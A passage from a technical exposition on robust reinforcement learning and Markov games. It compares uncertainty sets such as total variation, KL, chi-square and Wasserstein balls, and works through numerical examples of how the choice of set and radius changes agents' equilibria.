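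$$T_\sigma(p,u)=u_{\min}+\max_{0\le\alpha\le \mathrm{sp}(u)}\Big\{\sum_s p(s)\min\{u(s)-u_{\min},\alpha\}-\sigma\alpha\Big\}.$$

The formula caps values at $\alpha$ above the minimum. At a radius of 0.2, the best choice is $\alpha=10$, which leaves every value unchanged. At a radius of 0.7, the adversary can move all probability out of the best state, the best choice falls to $\alpha=5$, and the backup is 11.

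Papers define the radius differently. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) uses $\sigma/2$ in the dual penalty where Wang uses $\sigma$. This is correct when the radius limits the sum of absolute differences rather than half of it. A radius of 0.2 then lets the adversary move only 0.1 of the probability mass, and the backup in the example is 16.5.

### Contamination

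Jiao and Li take their set from a model of corrupted data that Huber introduced in robust statistics in 1965. It contains every mixture $(1-R)p+Rp'$, where $p'$ is any distribution over states. The worst $p'$ puts all its weight on the worst state, so the backup is

$$T_R(p,u)=(1-R)\,pu+R\,u_{\min}.$$

With probability $1-R$ the next state is drawn from the simulator's row, and with probability $R$ the adversary chooses it. In the example this gives 0.8 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 16.0.

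The contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of the same radius, because replacing a fraction $R$ of a distribution moves at most $R$ of its probability. Its adversary is weaker because it cannot choose which outcomes to suppress. It takes 20 per cent of every outcome's probability, including the 0.1 already on the worst state, and puts the total on the worst state, so the worst row is (0.28, 0.24, 0.48). The formula is also linear in the nominal row, which later simplifies averaging over the other agents.

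### Kullback-Leibler and chi-square

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(s)} .$$

It measures changes in ratios, and it is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to a state that $p$ rules out. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, compute the backup from the dual

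$$T_\sigma(p,u)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_s p(s)\,e^{-u(s)/\lambda}-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

The formula comes from letting the adversary choose any distribution $q$, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of divergence. The adversary minimises $qu+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ by multiplying each nominal probability by $e^{-u(s)/\lambda}$ and rescaling. The minimum is the logarithmic term in the formula. Any $q$ in the ball has a divergence of at most $\sigma$, so subtracting $\lambda\sigma$ from this minimum gives a lower bound on $qu$, and the right $\lambda$ makes the bound exact.

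In the example, the maximum is at $\lambda\approx6.03$ and the backup is about 15.2. The worst-case row is roughly (0.29, 0.38, 0.33). The adversary nearly triples the worst state's probability, raises the middle state's by about a quarter, and cuts the best state's by 45 per cent.

The chi-square divergence also compares each change with the nominal probability:

$$\chi^2(q,p)=\sum_s\frac{(q(s)-p(s))^2}{p(s)} .$$

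By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an adversary with radius $\sigma$ can lower the expected value by at most $\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_p(u)}$. The variance here is 11.25, so the fall is $\sqrt{2.25}=1.5$ and the backup is 16.0. The worst row, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), attains the bound. At a larger radius the same recipe would eventually make a probability negative. The general formula in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* handles this by cutting off high values, as the total variation dual does:

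$$T_\sigma(p,u)=\max_\alpha\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[\min\{u,\alpha\}]-\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\min\{u,\alpha\})}\Big\}.$$

### Wasserstein

The Wasserstein distance uses information that the other four ignore, namely how far apart the states are. Moving probability costs more the further it travels. For a metric $d$ on the states and an exponent $k\ge1$, the ball of Xu and colleagues contains every $q$ that the adversary can make from $p$ at a total cost of at most $\sigma$, where moving an amount $m$ from $s$ to $s'$ costs $m\,d(s,s')^k$. By linear-programming duality,

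$$T_\sigma(p,u)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\sum_s p(s)\min_{s'}\big[u(s')+\lambda\,d(s,s')^k\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

For a given price $\lambda$, each piece of probability moves to the state where its value plus its transport cost is lowest.

Suppose the three states lie on a line, one metre apart in order of value, and $k=1$. Each unit of transport cost then lowers the backup by 5, so a radius of 0.2 lowers it by 1, to 16.5. The radius has units, so if the designer measures the same line in centimetres but keeps the number 0.2, the backup is 17.49.

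The last column below adds a fourth state, with value 0, that the simulator never reaches from this row. For the Wasserstein set, the new state is one metre beyond the state with value 10.

| Set, radius 0.2 | A worst row over 10, 15, 20 | Backup | Backup with the unreachable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| Contamination | 0.28, 0.24, 0.48 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
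| Kullback-Leibler | 0.29, 0.38, 0.33 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Chi-square | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Wasserstein | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 16.5 | 15.75 |

### Why equal radii are not equally cautious

The same radius means something different in each set. The next table compares the sets for the original three states on three measures: the smallest radius at which the set contains the row (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the fall in value at a radius of 0.002, and the radius at which the backup reaches its minimum of 10.

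| Set | Radius that includes (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | Fall at radius 0.002 | Radius at which the backup is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Contamination | 0.33 | 0.015 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.17 | 0.21 | 2.30 |
| Chi-square | 0.47 | 0.15 | 9 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.5 |

For small radii, the worst-case expected value falls in proportion to the radius under total variation, but in proportion to the square root of the radius under Kullback-Leibler and chi-square. With either of these two, dividing the radius by 100 divides the fall by only about 10. At a radius of 0.2, Kullback-Leibler is only slightly more pessimistic than total variation, but at 0.002 it lowers the value about ten times as much. If an experiment compares two distances at the same radius, differences in its results may therefore come from different amounts of caution.

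Choosing the radii so that two distances give the same worst-case value on one row of the transition kernel doesn't make them agree on other rows. For example, a Kullback-Leibler radius of about 0.154 and a total variation radius of 0.2 both give 15.5 on one row. On another row, which leads with certainty to the state worth 20, the same total variation radius lowers the value to 18, while the Kullback-Leibler radius leaves it at 20.

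The Kullback-Leibler column ends at 2.30 because a distribution that puts all its probability on one state $s$ has divergence $\log(1/p(s))$ from the nominal distribution $p$, which is $\log 10\approx2.30$ when $p(s)=0.1$. Wang and colleagues prove that the single-agent problem becomes worst-path reinforcement learning once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability. The agent then plans for the worst sequence of states that can occur in the simulator, however unlikely its transitions are, and raising the radius further has no effect.

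### Next states the simulator never produces

A row's support is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. Total variation and contamination balls over all distributions let the adversary put probability on states outside the nominal support. Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls do not, at any finite radius, because their formulas divide by the nominal probability. In the four-state example, the new state lowers the agent's value by another 2 under total variation or contamination and has no effect under Kullback-Leibler or chi-square. Farhat and colleagues use the term "support shift" for the case where the worst row leaves the nominal support. Ghosh and colleagues' definition of the total variation ball excludes this case.

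Wasserstein balls allow the adversary to move probability to unreachable states, but moving it farther uses more of the radius. If the new state is one metre beyond the state worth 10, the adversary moves the 0.1 of probability on the state worth 10 to the new state, then moves 0.05 there from the state worth 15. If the new state were ten metres beyond, moving probability there would lower the value less per metre than moves among the original three states, and the backup would stay at 16.5.

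The restriction is sensible when the simulator assigns zero probability only to impossible transitions. A robot cannot cross a warehouse in one step, so a ball that allows this adds a disturbance that will never happen. However, a zero may also mean that the simulator omits a possible event, such as the permanent failure in the earlier breakdown example. A Kullback-Leibler or chi-square ball around that simulator's rows never includes the failure, however large its radius.

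One remedy is to give every conceivable failure a small nominal probability, but the result then depends heavily on that probability, which the designer may have little basis for choosing. The table shows the highest failure probability that each adversary can reach at a radius of 0.2, for a row with only two outcomes.

| Nominal probability of failure | Total variation | Contamination | Kullback-Leibler | Chi-square |
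|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.0004 |
| 0.0001 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.122 | 0.054 |

A Kullback-Leibler uncertainty set can allow a failure that occurs once in a million simulated transitions to occur once in 45, but it rules out any failure that the simulator never produces.

### How the radius compounds over time

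A total variation radius limits how much an agent's position can matter to it. In the tail formula, every probability is at most 1, so the integrand is at most $1-\sigma$. For every row $p$, then,

$$u_{\min}\le T_\sigma(p,u)\le u_{\min}+(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sp}(u).$$

The agent's choice of row can change its worst-case continuation value by at most $1-\sigma$ times the spread. The current reward adds at most 1 to the difference between two states, so Wang obtains

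$$\mathrm{sp}(V_{i,h})\le1+(1-\sigma_i)\,\mathrm{sp}(V_{i,h+1})\le\sum_{k=0}^{H-h}(1-\sigma_i)^k\le\min\{H,1/\sigma_i\}.$$

Over 100 stages, the values of two states can differ by up to 100 in the simulator, but their robust values differ by less than 10 with a radius of 0.1. The robust values themselves can still be large. If every state gives a reward of 1 per stage, all states have the same robust value of 100.

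The bound requires an adversary that can reach the worst state from every row. If the simulator is deterministic, Kullback-Leibler balls, chi-square balls, and total variation balls that exclude unreachable states all leave every row unchanged, so the spread can grow to $H$ at any radius.

The compounding is easy to interpret under contamination, where each transition has a chance $R$ of a disturbance that sends the process to the agent's worst state. With $R=0.05$, over 50 transitions, the chance of no disturbance is $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08, and the expected number of disturbances is 2.5.

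This is too pessimistic if disturbances are rare or mostly mild. A designer who wants to cover a 5 per cent chance of a disturbance in a run of 50 transitions needs $R\approx0.001$, because $1-0.999^{50}\approx0.05$. Setting $R=0.05$ confuses a probability per run with a probability per transition, and makes disturbances about 50 times as frequent as intended. The adversary can also make disturbances too severe, because it always uses the worst state in the whole game. One catastrophic state therefore lowers the value of every row, even rows from which the real system could not reach that state directly. Any measured error must be expressed per transition before it can serve as the radius of a row.

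### Why a larger radius can make agents less careful

The term $R\,u_{\min}$ in the contamination backup is the same for every state and joint action at a given stage, so it lowers the agent's value without affecting which action is better. Leaving it out gives the recursion for the simulator's own game with a reward $t$ stages ahead multiplied by $(1-R)^t$. Backward induction therefore finds the same equilibria in the robust game and this discounted game. Increasing $R$ to make the agent more robust has the same effect on its choices as making it less patient. Farhat and colleagues cite this kind of equivalence between contamination and discounting for a single agent.

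A vehicle at the junction earns 0.3 immediately if it goes, and 1 at the next stage if the junction is clear. With $R=0.5$, a vehicle expects 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 if both go, and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 if it waits while the other goes. If the other vehicle waits, going is worth 0.675 and waiting 0.50. Going is better in both cases, so both vehicles go, which is the joint action most likely to block the junction. This happens at any $R$ above 5/11, and for a total variation ball over all distributions at any radius above 0.45. Under Kullback-Leibler, both vehicles waiting is an equilibrium at any radius above about 0.006, because the simulator never produces a blockage when both wait and the adversary therefore cannot create one.

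A radius of 0.5 is extreme, but long games show a similar effect at small radii. Suppose a machine pays 1 per stage until it breaks down for good, which happens with probability 0.05 per transition. Maintenance costs 0.5 per stage and lowers this probability to 0.01. Over 100 stages in the simulator, constant maintenance returns about 31.7 and no maintenance about 19.9. A total variation radius of 0.1 raises the breakdown probability to 0.11 with maintenance and 0.15 without it. Maintenance then returns 0.5/0.11, or about 4.5, while no maintenance returns 1/0.15, or about 6.7. An agent that plans for these higher probabilities stops maintaining the machine because it expects the machine to fail soon anyway. Over a long horizon, the agent switches at a radius of only 0.03.

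A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 leads to the opposite choice. The adversary can then raise the probability of a breakdown to about 0.08 with maintenance and 0.17 without, so maintenance is worth about 6.2 and neglect about 5.8. This adversary is harsher than the total variation one on the neglected machine, but it can add less to the probability of a breakdown when the nominal probability is lower, so maintenance is still the better choice. A total variation adversary adds 0.1 whether or not the agent maintains the machine.

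A designer who adopts a robust set to make agents careful should therefore check how much influence the set leaves them. With a total variation radius of 1, they have none, because every row allows every next-state distribution and the worst continuation value is the same for all joint actions. The game then splits into separate one-stage games, and each agent considers only its immediate reward.

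### When agents use different radii or distances

A vehicle with better sensors might use a smaller radius than the others, and an operator with more to lose might choose a larger one. One agent's radius doesn't change how another agent evaluates a given joint policy, but it can change which policies are equilibria.

Suppose two operators have identical rewards and share a road. To repair it, each must give up a reward of 1 now, and each then receives 0.1 more in each of the next 20 stages. In the simulator, these later rewards total 2. With contamination, an operator using $R=0.05$ values them at 1.22 and wants the repair, while an operator using $R=0.1$ values them at 0.79 and refuses. The operators disagree even though they would receive the same rewards in any environment.

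Agents may also use different distances. Let vehicle 1 at the junction have a total variation ball of radius 0.1 over all distributions, and let vehicle 2 have a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.025. Both balls raise the chance of a blockage from 0.25 to about 0.35 when one vehicle goes. Their only important difference concerns the case where both wait, in which the simulator rules out a blockage. Vehicle 1 allows for a probability of 0.1 and vehicle 2 for none. The worst-case returns, with vehicle 1's first, are:

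| | Vehicle 2 goes | Vehicle 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 goes | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.95, 0.65 |
| Vehicle 1 waits | 0.65, 0.95 | 0.90, 1.00 |

Whatever vehicle 1 does, vehicle 2 does better by waiting, and vehicle 1's best response is to go. Either vehicle could have had the right of way in the simulator, but the only equilibrium of the robust game gives it to vehicle 1, which then averages 1.05 in the simulator against vehicle 2's 0.75. This happens because vehicle 1's uncertainty set includes a blockage that cannot occur in the simulator.

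## Sets that tie errors together across actions, features or states

A joint-action set applies its distance to each row separately, but a simulator's errors usually have causes that affect many rows at once. For example, a wrong friction coefficient distorts every transition in which a wheel or gripper touches something.

Suppose a robot has to push a box across a floor and then stop at a mark. It succeeds at pushing with probability $0.9+x$ and at stopping with probability $0.9-x$, where $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and measures how much more slippery the floor is than in the simulator. The probability that it does both is $(0.9+x)(0.9-x)=0.81-x^2$, which is 0.80 in the worst case. If $x$ is chosen separately for each step to give the worst case, the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the floor would have to be sticky during the push and slippery during the stop.

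If a slippery floor made both steps harder, the worst case would be 0.64 whether or not the steps shared $x$. Choosing the errors separately is therefore too pessimistic only when an error that hurts the agent in one row would help it in another.

### Products over states only

McMahan and colleagues study sets that are products over stages and states but not over joint actions, which the literature calls s-rectangular:

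$$\mathcal{U}_i=\bigotimes_{h,s}\,\mathcal{U}_{i,h}(s).$$

Each piece $\mathcal{U}_{i,h}(s)$ contains whole tables $q=(q_a)_a$, with one row for each joint action. The adversary's choice at one state does not restrict its choice at another, but the rows within a state can depend on each other. The robust Bellman equation becomes

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{U}_{i,h}(s)}\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\left[r_{i,h}(s,a)+q_a V_{i,h+1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}\right].$$

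The minimum is now outside the average over joint actions. The adversary knows the policy, but it must choose all the rows before the agents draw their actions.

Tying errors together can determine whether a traffic light is a robust CCE. Suppose the junction slopes, so that the probability of a blockage is $0.25+x$ when vehicle 1 goes alone and $0.25-x$ when vehicle 2 does, with $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The other two rows are certain. A vehicle that obeys the light goes alone half the time and waits for the other half the time, so it averages 0.90 for every $x$. A vehicle that ignores the light can guarantee itself at most 0.825, for example by always waiting. The light is therefore a robust CCE. If the two errors vary separately within the same range, obeying guarantees only 0.80, as before, and the light is not a robust CCE.

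With these sets, even a single agent may have to randomise. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent always takes the same action, its probability of reaching the good state could be 0, but if it chooses between the two with equal probability, it reaches the good state with probability 1/2 whatever $p$ is. The agent is in effect playing matching pennies against nature. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a greedy Q-learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, cannot represent the solution of matching pennies and cycles instead. In a robust game, it is therefore not enough to compare a policy only with deterministic deviations, because a mixture may guarantee more than any of the actions in it.

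### Robustness as regularisation

A regularised game is an ordinary game in which each agent's objective also includes a penalty that depends on the policies. Designers often add such penalties to stabilise learning or encourage exploration. McMahan and colleagues show that every robust game with an s-rectangular set is equivalent to a regularised one, under mild conditions on the set.

The derivation is short for a one-stage game with uncertain rewards. Let the matrix $r_i$ hold agent $i$'s nominal rewards, with a row for each of its own actions and a column for each combination of the others' actions. Let $\mathcal{E}_i$ be the set of possible errors. Then

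$$\min_{E\in\mathcal{E}_i}\pi_i^\top(r_i+E)\,\pi_{-i}=\pi_i^\top r_i\,\pi_{-i}-\Omega_i(\pi),\qquad \Omega_i(\pi)=\max_{E\in\mathcal{E}_i}\left(-\pi_i^\top E\,\pi_{-i}\right).$$

The robust value is the nominal value minus a penalty, so the robust Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with penalty $\Omega_i$.

Suppose the squares of all the errors in the matrix add up to at most $\alpha^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the largest possible loss is

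$$\Omega_i(\pi)=\alpha\,\lVert\pi_i\rVert_2\,\lVert\pi_{-i}\rVert_2,$$

which the adversary attains by making each error proportional to the probability of its cell. The norm $\lVert\pi_i\rVert_2$ is 1 for a deterministic policy and $1/\sqrt{A_i}$ for a uniform one. Randomising therefore lowers the penalty, because the adversary has to spread one error budget over more cells.

If the junction's table is such a game with $\alpha=0.1$, and vehicle 2 waits, then vehicle 1's robust payoff from going with probability $g$ is $1+0.05g-0.1\sqrt{g^2+(1-g)^2}$. The highest payoff is 0.959, at $g\approx0.69$, compared with 0.95 for always going. Vehicle 2's best response is still to wait, so these strategies form an equilibrium. If every cell instead had its own error of up to 0.1, all payoffs would fall by 0.1 and vehicle 1 would always go.

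Conversely, McMahan and colleagues also prove that penalties that multiply norms of the agents' policies, like the one above, correspond to balls of reward errors. An agent trained with such a penalty therefore has a guarantee that holds for every reward error in that ball.

The guarantee is harder to interpret for entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus of $-\tau\log\pi_i(a_i)$ whenever agent $i$ takes action $a_i$. An uncertainty set reproduces this bonus only if the lowest possible reward for an action is its nominal reward plus $-\tau\log\pi_i(a_i)$, up to a term the agent cannot influence. (McMahan and colleagues print the logarithm with the opposite sign, which would penalise randomising.) The set of possible rewards therefore changes with the agent's policy. McMahan and colleagues call the solutions provably robust, but the guarantee does not cover a fixed set of environments that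 a designer could compare with reality.

When transitions are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the continuation values. For a ball of radius $\beta$ around the table of rows at a state, it is $\beta\,\lVert V_{i,h+1}\rVert_2\,\lVert\pi_h(s)\rVert_2$ when both norms are Euclidean. But this ball contains tables whose rows are not probability distributions. If there are two next states, each with value 10, and $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for a deterministic joint policy is 1.41, although no change in the transition probabilities could lower the policy's value. If each row of errors must sum to zero, the penalty uses the deviation of $V_{i,h+1}$ from its mean across states instead of $V_{i,h+1}$, so it is zero in this example. For a joint-action set, the equivalent penalty is an average of one loss per row, so randomising does not in itself reduce it.

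### Why robust zero-sum games are hard to solve

The same equivalence explains why computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. McMahan and colleagues prove hardness for uncertain rewards even in two-player zero-sum games with one stage, one state and a separate interval of possible rewards for each joint action. Their proof turns any two-player game into a robust zero-sum game with the same equilibria.

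One way to do this starts with arbitrary payoff matrices $A$ and $B$ for the two players. Subtracting a large enough constant from both makes every entry of $A+B$ negative or zero without changing the equilibria. Player 1 then gets the nominal reward $(A-B)/2$ and player 2 gets its negative, with each reward allowed to err by up to $-(A+B)/2$. The worst-case rewards are therefore $A$ for player 1 and $B$ for player 2.

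For the junction, with 1.05 subtracted from every return, the construction gives vehicle 1 the following rewards. Vehicle 2's nominal rewards are the negatives of vehicle 1's, with the same margins of error.

| | Vehicle 2 goes | Vehicle 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 goes | 0 ± 0.55 | 0.15 ± 0.15 |
| Vehicle 1 waits | −0.15 ± 0.15 | 0 ± 0.05 |

Without the margins, each vehicle does better by going, whatever the other does. Adding them gives the game the same three equilibria as the original junction, including the two in which one vehicle goes and the other waits. Any two-player game can be rewritten this way as a robust zero-sum game, so a fast method for robust zero-sum games would also solve general two-player games. McMahan and colleagues prove hardness for uncertain transitions by using a second stage to reproduce the same uncertain rewards.

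The construction needs margins that depend on the combination of actions. If each margin is a sum $w_1(a_1)+w_2(a_2)$, player 1 cannot affect the second term and player 2 cannot affect the first. The players then behave as they would in an ordinary zero-sum game where player 1 receives $r-w_1+w_2$, with $r$ its nominal reward. If the margins are equal in every cell, the equilibria do not change.

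McMahan and colleagues generalise this to penalties that split into one term for each player's policy. They prove that if these terms are strongly convex and computable in polynomial time, a robust Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game can also be computed in polynomial time. For example, if the adversary has a separate error budget $\alpha$ for each of the opponent's actions, its worst errors are proportional to $\pi_i$ whatever the opponent does, and the penalty is $\alpha\lVert\pi_i\rVert_2$. With one budget for the whole table, the penalty contains the product $\lVert\pi_i\rVert_2\lVert\pi_{-i}\rVert_2$, which does not split. These efficient algorithms apply only to uncertain rewards.

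### Sets built on shared features

When there are too many rows to treat separately, a linear Markov game describes them all with a small number $d$ of factors. Each factor $\mu_{h,j}$ is a distribution over next states, and each row is a mixture of them:

$$P^0_h(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j(s,a)\,\mu^0_{h,j}.$$

The weights $\phi_j(s,a)$ are known, non-negative and sum to 1. In a d-rectangular set, the adversary can change each factor within its own ball, but not the weights. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses this set for a single agent, with total variation balls. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) uses it for games. The joint-action set is the special case in which every row is its own factor.

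Because the weights are non-negative, the adversary can minimise over each factor separately. Zheng and Lin also assume that the rewards are linear, $r_{i,h}(s,a)=\sum_j\phi_j(s,a)\,\eta_{i,h,j}$, so the worst-case value of a joint action is

$$Q_{i,h}(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j(s,a)\left[\eta_{i,h,j}+T_{\sigma_i}\big(\mu^0_{h,j},V_{i,h+1}\big)\right].$$

An agent needs only $d$ numbers per stage to represent this function, however many states and joint actions there are.

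If each row has its own ball, a linear simulator does not guarantee that the robust value is linear in the weights. Suppose one factor leads with certainty to a state worth 0 and another to a state worth 1. A chi-square ball of radius 0.2 leaves either factor unchanged, but it lowers the value of an equal mixture from 0.5 to about 0.28. Ghosh and colleagues likewise observe that the properties implied by a linear nominal kernel in ordinary games do not automatically hold in robust ones.

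Suppose that, at the junction, a "conflict" factor produces a blockage with probability 0.8 and a "quiet" factor always leaves the junction clear. The weight on conflict is 1 if both vehicles go, 0.3125 if one goes, and 0 if both wait. The uncertainty sets are total variation balls of radius 0.1 that exclude next states the simulator never produces. With a ball around each row, the probability of a blockage when one vehicle goes alone rises to 0.35, and both vehicles wait. With a ball around each factor, it rises only to 0.281. Going alone is still worth 1.019, more than the 1 from waiting, so the simulator's equilibria remain equilibria. Because an error in a factor affects a row only in proportion to the factor's weight, the radius of the factor balls must exceed 0.16 before both vehicles wait. If the balls include every distribution over next states, however, both sets add 0.1 to every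 probability of a blockage.

Zheng and Lin show that their algorithm learns an approximate robust CCE from interaction, with a regret bound that depends on $d$ rather than on the number of states. They assume that the agents know the weights, and that each agent's lowest robust value is zero at every stage under every policy. The adversary then moves probability to states that add nothing to the value, so a learner does not have to visit them. Adding a failure state with no rewards and no exit satisfies the second assumption. Zheng and Lin say that this loses no generality because optimal play in the simulator stays the same, but it changes the robust game, since every adversary can now send probability to the failure state.

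Grand-Clément proves for a single agent that shared factors do not prevent the adversary from combining incompatible errors, as long as rewards depend only on the current state and action. For any continuation values, the factor that is worst for one row is worst for every row that uses it, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it separately for each row. The same argument applies to a Markov game with a separate adversary for each agent. Zheng and Lin therefore get the same values from their set, a product over states and joint actions, as they would with shared factors.

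The argument fails if rewards depend on the next state, because different rows may then have different worst factors. Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor. In his construction, each state is a vertex of a graph, and all states have the same next-state distribution $p$. A move earns 0 if an edge joins the two vertices and 1 otherwise. After the first move, the lowest expected reward per stage is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest group of vertices that are all joined to each other. Computing $k$ is a standard NP-hard problem.

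### Sets with no product structure

When constraints connect rows at different states, even evaluating a fixed policy can be hard. Grand-Clément shows this with a process that has no actions. Its states are the $n$ vertices of a directed graph, and the adversary may choose any transition probabilities along the edges, provided the probabilities into each state also sum to 1. The process earns 1 whenever it visits its starting state, so the adversary tries to delay each return.

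The condition on incoming probabilities limits the average time between visits to $n$ stages. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It equals this bound only if every return takes exactly $n$ stages, which is possible only if the graph has a route that visits each vertex once and returns to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard, and so is computing the worst-case value, even though the set is convex and described by linear constraints.

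A shared parameter can also make the best action at a state depend on where the process began. Suppose $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. In state A, the agent earns $1-p$. In state B, it can choose a safe action that pays 0 or a risky one that pays $2p-1$. An agent that knows it starts in B chooses the safe action, because the risky one would pay $-1$ if $p$ were 0. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, always playing safe in B guarantees only 0, because A pays 0 when $p$ is 1. Taking the risky action half the time in B guarantees an expected payoff of 0.25 whatever $p$ is, because the risky action pays more when A pays less.

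This plan is unstable because the agent would prefer the safe action if it recalculated the worst case after reaching B. Backward induction recalculates the worst case at every state, so it cannot find the plan.

Memory can also help when parameters are shared, because knowing that the real kernel is fixed can then raise an agent's guarantee. With a joint-action set, this knowledge does not raise the guarantee. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the next state has the same unknown distribution everywhere, and the agent in effect bets on it at every stage. The best policy without memory guarantees −1/3 per stage. If the agent instead observes the state reached after the first move and bets on that state from the third stage onward, it guarantees −1/4 per stage from then on.

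### Budgets and physical parameters

Some coupled sets avoid these difficulties. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies a single agent whose adversary has one error budget for the whole kernel. It shows that such a set is a union of infinitely many product sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among the rows. From this it derives a dual formula and algorithms for evaluating a policy. The algorithms do much better than brute force in the paper's experiments. In the robot example, suppose the two success probabilities of 0.9 can fall by 0.1 in total. The worst division puts the whole reduction on one step, which leaves a 0.72 probability of succeeding twice, compared with 0.64 if each could fall by 0.1.

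Another kind of budget limits how often the adversary may depart from the simulator. Grand-Clément describes a model with at most $k$ departures in a run. Backward induction works again if the state includes the number of departures so far. In the earlier breakdown example, the adversary adds 0.01 to the breakdown probability at every transition and lowers the return from 100 to about 63. If it can do so only once, it chooses the first transition, and the return is 99.01. But the model assumes that the agent can count the departures. As Grand-Clément points out, an agent normally sees only the next state, which many distributions could have produced.

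A designer who knows the physical cause of the errors can also build the set from a few parameters, such as friction and sensor delay, so that every kernel in it is physically possible. With one parameter and a fixed joint policy, the designer can evaluate the policy on a grid of evenly spaced parameter values and take the lowest result. If each kernel in the set has a grid kernel within total variation distance $\delta$ of it at every state and joint action, the true worst case is at most $\delta H(H-1)/2$ below that result. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and this method does not provide a Bellman equation for improving the policy. Domain randomisation uses similar parameter ranges but usually trains for average performance over them.

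Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no work on Markov games in which a shared parameter or budget connects the rows of different states. Multi-agent papers mostly keep some product structure. Jiao and Li, for example, use a joint-action set. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) combines features with a set that depends on the other agents' policies. Roch and Wang suggest future research on uncertainty coupled across states and on a single worst-case kernel shared by all agents.

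Equilibria still exist for coupled sets if the horizon is finite, the set is compact and agents may use the full history of play. Each agent can then choose a complete plan before the first stage, which turns the game into a one-shot game with uncertain payoffs, so the existence results for such games apply. However, the number of plans grows very quickly with the horizon, and an agent that recalculates its worst case during play may want to abandon its plan, as in state B.

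## Centring the set on how the other agents are expected to play

A joint-action set is centred on the simulator's rows, which don't depend on the agents' policies. Shi, Gai and colleagues propose the fictitious set, whose centre also depends on the other agents' policies. For each state and each of its own actions, an agent averages the simulator's rows over the actions it expects from the others, then centres a single ball on the average.

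### The averaged centre

If the agents randomise independently, the centre for agent $i$'s action $a_i$ is

$$\bar P_{i,h}^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i,h}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P^0_h\big(\cdot\mid s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big),$$

where $a_{-i}$ lists the actions of all the other agents. The uncertainty set is the product of the balls around these centres:

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\pi)=\bigotimes_{h,s,a_i}\left\{q\in\Delta(\mathcal{S}) : \rho\big(q,\bar P_{i,h}^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s,a_i)\big)\le\sigma_i\right\}.$$

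With ten agents and five actions each, an agent now needs only five balls per stage and state, instead of about 9.8 million.

In the junction's simulator, the probability of a blockage is 0.8 if both vehicles go, 0.25 if one goes and 0 if both wait. If vehicle 2 goes with probability $g$, the centre of vehicle 1's uncertainty set gives a blockage probability of $0.8g+0.25(1-g)=0.25+0.55g$ if vehicle 1 goes and $0.25g$ if it waits.

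| Vehicle 2's policy | Blockage probability at the centre if vehicle 1 goes | If vehicle 1 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0.25 | 0 |
| Goes with probability 1/6 | 0.342 | 0.042 |
| Goes with probability 1/2 | 0.525 | 0.125 |
| Always goes | 0.80 | 0.25 |

When a common signal correlates the actions, agent $i$'s own action tells it something about what the others are doing. Shi and colleagues therefore weight the rows by the conditional probability of the others' actions:

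$$\bar P_{i,h}^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\frac{\pi_h(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)}{\pi_{i,h}(a_i\mid s)}\,P^0_h\big(\cdot\mid s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big).$$

Here $\pi_{i,h}(a_i\mid s)$ is the total probability that agent $i$ plays $a_i$. With independent policies it cancels, which gives back the simpler formula.

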